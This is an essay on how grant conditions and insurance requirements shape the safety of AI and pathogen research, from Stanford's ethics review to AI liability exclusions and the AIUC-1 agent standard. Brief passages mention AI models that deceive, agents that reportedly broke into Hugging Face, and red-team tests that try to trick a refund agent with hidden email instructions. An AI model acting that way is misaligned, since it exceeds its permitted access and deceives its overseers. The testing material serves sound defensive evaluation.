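Academic researchers need grants far more than frontier developers do, so a funder's conditions should influence them more. In 2020, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds projects across the university, agreed to withhold grants until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review.

American universities already review experiments on people, but under federal rules the reviewers are supposed to ignore the long-range effects of applying the findings. A project that trains a model on public data may need no review, even if a police state could later use the model to track dissidents. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe a review that Stanford used to try to fill this gap. They designed and ran the review themselves, so they were assessing their own work.

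### Stanford's review

Applicants add a statement of about a page to their proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain how they will design the project to reduce those risks. The organisers began asking for specific safeguards after some early applicants named risks but just argued that they were unlikely.

HAI first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors from different fields then read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and either clears each one or asks its researchers to respond. HAI releases the money once the process ends. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

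In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the small projects, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had missed. The panellists' most common concern was harm to particular groups, followed by misuse and a failure to involve the people the system would affect.

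One team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. In its statement, the team promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how it would protect the data and agreed to describe its privacy protections in every paper it published. Anyone can check whether the team kept that promise, but the promise would not stop a company from building the sensor without the protections.

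Expert review probably matters more than the form applicants fill in. A British funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, once asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their own work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Applicants said they felt unqualified for the task, and those who did better had brought in specialists from other fields. In the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, applicants filled in an ethics checklist and independent experts screened many of the proposals before funding, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes.

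### What the 58 percent means

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey about the Stanford review, and 58 percent of respondents said it had influenced their project's design. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent, which is wide because so few people responded. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects without a response, the share across all 35 would be nearer 38 percent.

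"Influenced" can mean anything from a new research question to a reworded paragraph. Bernstein and colleagues also interviewed 16 grantees, and only four could name a concrete change they had made. Two of the changes were significant, and one engineering team rethought its whole project around privacy. Six other grantees were too early in their projects to say. One said the panel had raised problems with data collection after the team had already collected its data.

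The larger problem is that the survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many researchers would have made similar changes without the review. Suppose 58 of 100 reviewed researchers say the review influenced their design. If 50 of 100 similar researchers who faced no review made comparable changes anyway, after talking to colleagues or reading about a scandal, the review would account for only eight of the 58. If only five did, it would account for 53.

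Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and some people had applied to HAI because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Every survey respondent was willing to go through the review again, but 37 percent of those the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required. A better test would be to review a random half of the funded proposals, then have outsiders compare the finished projects with the original plans without knowing which proposals had been reviewed.

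By November 2024 the programme had grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Reviewers found a risk of bias in 80 percent of HAI's projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61 percent. The submission gives no figure for how many of their promises researchers kept.

In one reported case, a team planning an AI tool to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised, from examples in the review's instructions, that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel thought the team's first safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. This led the reviewers to develop a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. The organisers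 chose this example, so it is probably not typical.

Stanford University (2023) reported that several major technology companies were using the review as a model. If a company copied the panel without the power to withhold money, its panel could only give advice, though that may still be useful.

Congress wanted NSF to do something similar. A 2022 law gave it 24 months to require applicants to address the ethical, social, safety and security issues in their work, though an applicant may answer that no risks are apparent, according to PolicyRisk's *Research ethics*. NSF missed the deadline. It was still collecting advice on the requirement in autumn 2024, as UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) reported. In late 2025 it postponed the next edition of its proposal guide while the White House rewrote the general rules for grants, according to a notice from the University of California, San Francisco.

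### After the reviewers lose their hold

AI conferences offer a larger test of whether researchers keep the promises they make to reviewers. A conference controls publication rather than money, but a researcher's career depends on both. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) covers papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where a reviewer had flagged an ethical concern. It compares the submitted versions of 446 rejected or withdrawn papers with the versions that later appeared elsewhere.

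| What changed after the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The real changes in the 76 papers included adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent and removing identifying details. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 complete review histories. Researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise a paper's score, then left those concessions out of the next version. One researcher told the team that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers."

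The study may miss the strongest effect, because a researcher who abandoned a project over an ethics flag would not have resubmitted it. It also doesn't compare the flagged papers with similar unflagged ones, so some of the 76 might have changed anyway. Conference reviewers see the work after the experiments are over, when changing the method means redoing them. HAI's panel comments before researchers receive the money, which should make its advice easier to follow.

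Nishi and colleagues recommend that researchers confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. A funder could do the equivalent by asking at each renewal what researchers have done about the promises in their original application.

### How rarely funders ask

American grant agencies have rarely attached AI-specific conditions to their funding. Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 federal grant notices from 2009 to 2024, excluding defence and intelligence. They searched for AI terms, read the 633 notices that matched, and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged recipients to use it. Only nine of the 407, about 2 percent, set criteria or conditions specific to AI.

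Several of the nine simply discouraged or banned AI. The Library of Congress barred recipients from using generative AI to write educational materials but allowed spellcheckers. In a programme on water pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning. The State Department restricted AI projects in one programme partly because it had nobody who could evaluate them.

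Agencies recommended AI for sensitive work. One notice from HUD, the housing department whose grants paid for facial recognition cameras, suggested using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction. Bateyko and Levy count 25 notices in areas where AI could affect people's rights, such as policing, education and health.

The data don't include notices from NSF or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, probably because both publish them on their own sites. Many other agencies don't upload the full text of theirs. The figures also leave out general conditions, such as civil rights rules, that can apply to AI without mentioning it. Still, the study suggests that the usual problem with federal AI grants is a lack of requirements, rather than researchers treating them as a formality. It can't show whether more conditions would have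 changed anything.

Development funders ask for little more. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year dedicated to AI for development, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition.

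They write for Eticas, which carried out several of the audits they discuss. One audit examined a Latin American government's system for predicting which children need protection. The international institution that had paid for the system prompted the audit. The system scored 3.9 million children. Its developers cited an accuracy measure of 0.94 out of 1, but at the threshold staff used, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later removed from their families. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never released it.

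Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to put five clauses in their agreements. The first would require recipients to accept independent evaluation from design through to use, with more scrutiny for systems that have more power over people. The project's budget would pay for the evaluation, so that nobody could treat it as optional.

Under the second clause, the evaluation measures what happens to people rather than how a model scores on tests, with help from local communities and experts. Such an evaluation would have shown that the child-welfare system missed children despite its score of 0.94. This approach suits welfare or medical systems that make thousands of decisions, because an auditor can track the results. For a rare catastrophe, a funder can't wait to measure the impact and would still need tests of the model.

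The third clause adds AI to the checks funders already make when they vet applicants and when they study a programme's results. The fourth settles publication in the contract, before anyone knows what the auditor will find. It is the cheapest of the five clauses and addresses what went wrong in 2020, although the contract would also need to protect children's data. The fifth requires spending on open tools that work with any company's model. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership in May 2026 that includes credits for Anthropic's models, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that health and education projects will come to depend on one company.

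Eticas sells audits, so it would gain if funders adopted the first clause. There is fairly good evidence that its audits find problems, but less that anyone fixes them. In thirteen lighter assessments in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, developers cooperated willingly, but a team that followed every recommendation earned no certificate, contract or further funding.

### Dangerous pathogens

US agencies have much more experience attaching conditions to biology funding than to AI funding. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten of them resume. The pause changed what those laboratories did because the funder could enforce it just by not paying.

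In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals one at a time. The agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to send it to reviewers at the health department, and it sent only a handful over the next five years. Few projects may have been dangerous, but an agency that wants to fund a proposal also has little reason to look for grounds to delay it.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The replacement, released in July 2026, ends federal funding for such work and tightens oversight of foreign collaboration, as CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

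The new US policy on high-risk pathogen research bans funding for seven kinds of experiment, including work that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. It covers all pathogens, and an independent board takes over reviews from funding agencies. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal money and be barred from new grants for up to five years, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the policy.

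*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026) reports that even supporters of tighter regulation feared the rules' wording was too vague. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said in an article reposted by Huxiu that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remained frozen, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports that infectious disease experts warned the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

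A funding ban can stop research, including research its designers may not have meant to stop. It does not apply to privately funded laboratories. The administration wants to regulate those too, but needs Congress to pass a law.

### EcoHealth Alliance

Enforcing a condition on research that continues is harder. In 2014 NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

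In 2016 NIH decided that EcoHealth's plans to make hybrid viruses did not fall under the pause, but it added a condition, largely in words that EcoHealth had suggested. If a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus, EcoHealth had to stop the experiment and tell NIH at once.

This was a specific, measurable safety condition, but NIH relied on the recipient to report its own breach. EcoHealth's last progress report was due in September 2019 and arrived in August 2021. It described mice that became sicker when infected with a hybrid virus than when infected with the original. NIH told Congress that EcoHealth should have reported the result immediately, while EcoHealth said it had reported it in 2018. NIH asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks to settle such questions but never received them. According to NIH, the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related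 to the one that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic.

NIH had already cut off the grant in April 2020, after Trump said he would end it. The health department's inspector general later found that NIH had not followed proper procedure, and that both NIH and EcoHealth had monitored the work poorly. The department suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and barred it from federal money for five years in January 2025, more than five years after the late report was due.

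The penalty was severe, and other grantees will have noticed. But it came after a pandemic, several congressional hearings and years of press coverage. In 2019, an ordinary grantee that filed a report late could reasonably have expected no penalty. NIH could have made the condition much stronger by requiring the Wuhan laboratory to share its raw data every few months and withholding the next payment until the data arrived.

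### Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen

Laboratories order custom DNA online from manufacturers. Someone could order parts of a dangerous virus this way, so many suppliers compare orders with known pathogens and check who the customer is. The US government only encouraged this screening until 2024, when it announced that recipients of federal life-science money would have to buy from suppliers that attested to doing it.

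The rule grew out of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, because officials worried that AI might help people design pathogens. Bateyko and Levy note that the White House exempted grants from its AI safeguards but applied risk controls to them in its biosecurity policy. The White House was therefore willing to use grant conditions under the same order, but not for AI itself.

The condition puts pressure on suppliers through their customers. A supplier that refuses to screen orders loses every federally funded laboratory in the country as a customer, and one that buys screening software for those laboratories' orders can use it for all its other orders at little extra cost. In principle, a grant condition could therefore protect against customers who have never applied for a grant.

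How well the federal rule works depends on how well suppliers screen orders. In 2023 a team led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The 36 included nearly all the tested suppliers from an industry group whose members had pledged to screen. The test took place before the rule, so it doesn't measure the rule's effect, but it shows that a supplier may honestly attest to screening and still miss dangerous orders. A funder could repeat the test every year and bar grantees from buying from suppliers that fail.

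The DNA screening rule for federal grantees has had little time to work. It was due to start in April 2025, but in May Trump ordered officials to revise it within 90 days. They missed that deadline, and a new policy followed in 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the security nonprofit NTI, calls the new system workable for federally funded science and recommends that Congress cover other buyers, who can still choose a supplier that doesn't screen.

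### Open access with and without penalties

Open-access rules, which require researchers to make their papers free to read, give the clearest evidence that penalties matter. Several funders have imposed almost the same requirement, but only some withhold money from researchers who ignore it. Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto compared 12 funders in *Nature* in 2018, using more than a million papers.

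About two-thirds of the papers were free to read. The share was close to 90 percent for NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, which had both begun to delay or withhold payments over missing papers. It was only about half for NSF and about a quarter for Canada's social science council, neither of which had such penalties.

Some of that difference comes from the field, because medical researchers have had a large free archive, PubMed Central, since 2000, while social scientists had nothing as convenient. Changes at each funder over time are better evidence. NIH made its policy compulsory in 2008, and compliance stuck at around 75 percent. In 2013 it started delaying the next year's money for projects with missing papers, and compliance passed 80 percent within about a year. At Wellcome, compliance rose from 55 percent to 69 percent over two years in which the charity withheld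 dozens of payments.

NIH did not need inspectors or experts to enforce its archiving requirement, because a computer can check whether a paper is in the archive, most grants come up for renewal every year, and a researcher can fix the problem in an afternoon. The archived paper is also what the funder wanted, so researchers can hardly comply without providing it. Funders have since tightened the requirement. NSF, for example, no longer allows a 12-month delay in making papers public for awards issued from 22 January 2026, according to University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*.

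Galdon Clavell and Magaard support their clauses by citing the open-access penalties and a 2005 rule under which medical journals refused to publish clinical trials that researchers had not publicly registered in advance. Registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. Registration makes it harder to hide a disappointing result by reporting a different one. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57 percent to 8 percent after registration became standard. That comparison, by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, divides the trials at the year 2000, so the journals' later rule can't explain the whole drop. But it suggests that public registration can change what researchers report.

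### Athena SWAN

The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), Britain's main health research funder, once used a grant condition to try to change how whole medical schools treated women, a bigger task than publishing a paper free of charge. Athena SWAN is a scheme that gives universities and their departments bronze, silver or gold awards for work on gender equality. In 2011 England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, announced that medical schools would need a silver award to be shortlisted for certain large NIHR grants. The condition applied to a 2016 competition that awarded £816 million to 20 research centres.

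Medical schools responded as soon as Davies made the announcement, five years before they could lose any money. Many that had ignored the scheme began collecting figures on recruitment and promotion, writing action plans and applying for awards. Panels of academics judged the applications and turned many down.

The effects on women's careers are less clear. Pavel Ovseiko and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2020 that women held more of the mid-level leadership posts in NIHR's centres, and controlled more of the money, after NIHR introduced the condition. But women were advancing in British medicine generally. The economist Ian Gregory-Smith compared medical schools and found improvement across the sector, but little sign that schools with silver awards had improved faster. His comparison may understate the condition's effect, since schools without the award were often working towards it.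 Danula Gamage and Almudena Sevilla studied universities more widely and found that the pay gap narrowed after accreditation, but that women were no more likely to become professors.

Staff complained about the work of applying, which could take months and fill scores of pages. Women often did most of it, which left them less time for the research that would have earned them promotion. An independent review in 2020 recommended making the process much simpler. That September, as part of a government campaign against bureaucracy in research, NIHR dropped the requirement and asked applicants for more general evidence of their commitment to equality.

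Many universities kept their awards after they no longer needed them for the grants, perhaps because they had come to value the scheme or wanted the award for recruitment. Either way, the condition had made a voluntary award normal across a profession within a few years. Supporters of funding conditions hope to do the same for AI safety tests.

### What separates the conditions that worked

The three signs of box-ticking (nearly everyone passes, the payer never withholds money, and those who pass do no better) give mixed evidence in these cases.

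| Condition | Does nearly everyone pass? | Has the payer withheld money? | Do those that pass do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review | Yes, all 41 in the first year | Only until the review ended | Nobody has compared them |
| Reviews of pathogen research, 2017 onwards | Most projects never reached the reviewers | Yes, but years late for EcoHealth | Accidents are too rare to compare |
| Screened DNA suppliers | Probably, since suppliers attest for themselves | Too early to judge | Nobody has compared them |
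| Open access with penalties | No, about a quarter failed before penalties | Yes, routinely | Yes, because passing is the result the funder wants |
| Athena SWAN silver award | No, panels rejected many applications | Schools without it could not compete in 2016 | Little difference |

Stanford's review shows two of the signs, yet it has some of the better evidence of changed projects. Its panel negotiates with researchers until it is satisfied, so a high pass rate is to be expected if the process works. To find out whether the negotiations had a real effect, the university would have to check later whether researchers kept their promises. By contrast, the Athena SWAN award was hard to get and real money depended on it, but it rewarded schools for a careful account of their efforts rather than for faster progress for women.

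So neither withholding money nor requiring a demanding application is enough. The open-access condition worked best because NIH could check compliance itself and had another payment to delay. EcoHealth's condition was at least as precise, but NIH could see only what EcoHealth chose to report. Review also changes less when it comes late. The Stanford grantee who had already collected the data could not use the panel's advice, and most of the researchers whose papers ICLR flagged did not redo their experiments.

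A condition that researchers publish their safety evaluations would probably work much as open-access conditions do, since a funder can check whether a document is online. A condition that they stop an experiment if a model shows signs of deception would have the same weakness as EcoHealth's, because the laboratory would run the test, interpret the result and decide whether to report it. To enforce such a condition, a funder would need regular access to the raw results and someone able to interpret them, while it still had money to withhold.

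## Can insurers tell safe AI companies from unsafe ones?

Insurers have already tried to tell careful companies from careless ones in computer security, and the results are cited as a model by supporters of AI insurance and as a warning by critics. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s and covered very little. An applicant filled in a questionnaire about its firewalls, passwords and staff training. The insurer usually based the price on the company's revenue or assets, then adjusted it up or down. A 2019 study by Sasha Romanosky of RAND and colleagues examined the policies, questionnaires and pricing rules that insurers had filed with American states, and found that insurers asked surprisingly little about an applicant's technology.

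Schwarcz and Wolff point out that questionnaires also tend not to show how a company has set up its safeguards. Multi-factor login, for example, requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. A company can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor login if it asks for the code when staff read their email but not when an administrator logs into a server.

In 2019 and 2020, ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, cost insurers far more than they had expected. Insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. By about 2021, many would cover only applicants that used multi-factor login for remote access, email and administrators' accounts. Many also wanted backups that an intruder could not reach and software that monitored each computer for suspicious activity. Some made customers sign a separate attestation about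 their logins.

Travelers, one of the largest American insurers, took a customer to court over such an attestation in July 2022. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, had stated that it used multi-factor login for administrators' accounts, and Travelers sold it a cyber policy that April. Ransomware attackers struck in May. Travelers investigated and found that the manufacturer used multi-factor login to protect its firewall but not its servers. It asked a federal court to cancel the policy as though it had never existed. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation in August, so no judge had to decide the dispute.

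Travelers avoided paying, but it learned about the servers only after criminals had broken into them. The case probably made other executives read the form more carefully before signing, though it did nothing to help insurers find false answers before an attack.

### Whether the required controls reduced claims

Two 2023 studies found that multi-factor login has a much larger benefit for individual accounts than for whole companies. Microsoft researchers reported that it cut the risk of an attacker taking over a business account on the company's cloud service by more than 99 percent. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers to a security questionnaire with its claims records and found that companies that used multi-factor login widely were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. For example, if seven in 100 companies without it had an incident, about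 five in 100 companies with it would.

Both results can be right, because a company has many accounts and an attacker needs only one way in. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor login. The parent company's policy required multi-factor login on all such systems, so an honest executive could easily have stated on an insurer's form that it was in place.

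Marsh McLennan got its strongest result for "hardening", which means removing unneeded features and insecure default settings. Companies that did this were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. But they may also have had better security staff who stopped some attacks in other ways, so a careless company that hardened its systems only to satisfy an insurer might benefit less.

Some newer insurers look for weaknesses themselves. Coalition, an American cyber insurer, scans its customers' systems from the internet. In 2023, customers that had left a certain Cisco security device exposed were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. This is good evidence that an insurer can identify riskier customers when it can see the weakness without asking. But an outside scan can't reveal most of what happens inside a network, including the server logins that Travelers got wrong.

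Industry totals do not show whether the new requirements worked. American insurers paid out roughly 70 percent of their standalone cyber premiums in claims in 2020, and less than half in 2022. But if an insurer doubles its prices and pays the same claims, that share halves without anyone becoming safer. Payments to ransomware gangs fell by about 40 percent in 2022, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine also disrupted several gangs that year. Payments then rose to a record of more than $1 billion in 2023, while insurers still had their requirements in place.

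After ransomware cost insurers money, they made multi-factor login an ordinary condition of cover within about two annual renewals. CSIS, the think tank that called insurance the only regulator to work at the speed of the technology, is right that they moved quickly. But New York's financial regulator had required banks and insurers to use multi-factor login for remote access since March 2018, before the ransomware losses.

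CSIS also concedes that cyber insurers never got tools to see inside their customers' security, never pooled incident data systematically and never agreed on standards an auditor could check. A more positive article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, credits insurers' questionnaires and discounts with improving security across the whole industry, but gives no figures.

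Cyber insurers could have learned much more from their own claims, but their files don't always record which safeguards a victim had in place, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. In 2023, researchers at RUSI, a British think tank, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were more likely to pay ransoms, though critics accuse insurers of financing ransomware by reimbursing those payments.

Cyber insurers made a useful safeguard common, but they mostly relied on customers to report whether they had it. Their record is therefore better evidence that insurers can get customers to adopt a safeguard than that insurers can check whether it is in place.

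### Nine criteria for an insurable risk

An insurer can reward careful users of AI only if it is willing to insure AI. Insurers often judge new kinds of risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content.

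| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Main problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic checks, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could afford the worst case | One fault could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and damage to reputation can be large |
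| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the risk | Data are scarce, though this should improve in the medium term |
| Information | The customer doesn't know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI |
| Premiums | The price covers claims and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most |
| Policy limits | Customers can buy enough cover | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
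| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
| Law | The cover is legal | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

The worst problems are all in the first five criteria, which decide whether an insurer can price the risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a summary of the same research, singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information. The Geneva Association calls its ratings "inherently subjective" and offers them as a starting point for discussion.

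The problem with average loss looks the easiest of the three to reduce. CSIS lists AI-related losses that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The average of those two figures would be of little use to an insurer. But a chatbot that misleads a passenger and a lawsuit over training data are different risks, and an insurer can sell separate policies for them, as it does for burglary and fire.

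Maximum possible loss is harder to deal with because so many companies use the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". An insurer can't protect itself from such a mistake by choosing careful customers, since careful and careless ones could all claim in the same week.

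Poor information is the most direct obstacle to insurers rewarding safety. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 participants in mid-2025 and reported that insurers can't always tell whether a customer uses AI at all. The riskiest customers may also be the keenest to buy, which economists call adverse selection. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for businesses, those whose companies had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for cover. Such companies could be careless, or they could have learned to take the risk seriously, and an insurer would need to examine their internal practices to know which.

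### Excluding AI altogether

An insurer that can't tell good users of AI from bad ones can refuse to cover any of them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three standard AI exclusions to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. The exclusions were written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for the industry. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, when the harm arises from generative AI. Another excludes only that last category, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products and finished work, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

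The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. That definition covers an ordinary chatbot. Rosanes (2026) writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job, even if the contractor had checked the estimate.

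The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion in directors' and professional liability policies for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The insurer would have grounds to refuse a claim even if the plaintiff only alleged that the company had used AI.

State regulators have approved most of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, but nobody has published a reliable count of the policies that contain one. Rosanes (2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state filing records for such exclusions by 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none. But these records show only that an insurer may use the wording. If an insurance group files three exclusions for each of five subsidiaries in 49 states, it creates 735 records before any customer's policy contains an exclusion. The count therefore doesn't support the article's headline,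 *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

Some insurers that obtained permission have not used it. AIG had filed an exclusion by April, but CSIS reports that it had no plans to apply it. The article from Big "I" quotes a forecast that 95 percent of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately, which was probably much too high. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at ISO's parent company, Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurance Business' *Most carriers are silent on AI* (2026) reported in September that most insurers had still not addressed AI explicitly, though by then the broker Gallagher had seen the exclusions start to appear in liability policies, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*.

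Competition may be slowing the adoption of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive and some insurers might prefer to charge extra for AI. The chief executive of the broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

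Cover also depends on which policy a claim falls under. According to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover for AI risks, while some insurers have put the broadest exclusions into policies that cover directors and those that cover employment disputes. A company might therefore be covered if a criminal uses AI to break into its network, but not if its own hiring software discriminates.

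Most policies that cover AI today do so because they don't exclude it. In July 2026 AIUC, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, published a report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimating that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in policies that neither mention nor price it. Insurers that issued those policies have asked the customers nothing about AI and have no condition to enforce. The same month, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

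### What the insurers that cover AI ask for

Munich Re comes closest to basing its prices on how safely a system behaves. It has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Its experts examine the system, then Munich Re and the customer agree on a performance level, such as a maximum error rate. The policy pays if the system does worse, and the price depends on the measured error rate. For some losses, the customer doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, describe this as similar to parametric insurance, which pays when a measurement crosses a set line. The method suits a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re has evaluated and insured, because someone can later check whether the tool's answers were right.

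Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, also assesses a model before insuring it. Its policy covers legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, including by inventing facts. Its chief executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that it pays when a model performs worse than expected. For example, a chatbot's accuracy might drop from 95 percent to 85 percent. An insurer can price such a policy if it can predict how often the model will fail, even if that is often. A system that is wrong 10 percent of the time every year could be easier to insure than one that is usually wrong 2 percent of the time but occasionally wrong far more often.

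Other insurers ask for less. Underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer in London, require customers to answer structured questions about how they govern their AI. The answers may reveal customers who have never thought about AI governance, but the questions have the same weakness as a cyber questionnaire. An hour is too short to test an agent properly, but the chief executive of Testudo, another start-up with Lloyd's backing, told Ross (2026) that the company can quote a price in that time from "high-level factors".

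AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, added AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not for customers of outside services such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can more easily check a model's training data and testing when the customer controls the model, but most businesses that use AI don't control the models they use.

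### AIUC-1

AIUC requires more of its customers than any of these insurers do. Its standard, AIUC-1, has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC revises it every quarter. The table lists the requirements that, as of late 2025, were most relevant to whether an AI agent does what it should.

| Subject | What the company must do | What a company could pass without preventing |
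|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Test before release, add safeguards and have outsiders test them | Harmful behaviour that no tester provoked |
| Answers outside the agent's job | Keep the agent to its subject and have outsiders test the limits | Harm done within the job |
| Invented facts | Reduce them and have outsiders test for them | Errors on questions that testers can't answer either |
| Actions through other software | Restrict unsafe actions and have outsiders test the restrictions | Bad use of a permitted action |
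| Human control | Flag risky output for review and let people intervene | Reviewers who approve everything |
| Records and failure plans | Log what the agent does and decide who responds to failures | The failure itself |
| Catastrophic misuse | Block help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Harm that the system causes without a malicious user |

For autonomous agents, the restrictions on actions matter most. Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds of up to $100. A tester might pose as an angry customer, invent an emergency, or hide an instruction in an email that the agent reads, to see whether the agent pays out $5,000. An insurer learns much more from 1,000 such attempts than from a statement that the agent has a spending limit.

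An independent auditor checks the company's policies and technical controls. AIUC's first accredited auditor was Schellman, an American firm that also audits data security. Outside testers must repeat the technical tests at least every three months, and a certificate lasts a year. This is clearly better than an annual form, but a company can change its agent or the underlying model the day after a test.

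AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. It earns more when more companies pass. The insurers whose capital backs its policies would lose money if the certificates were worthless, so they have a reason to keep the standard rigorous, but only for losses that the policies cover.

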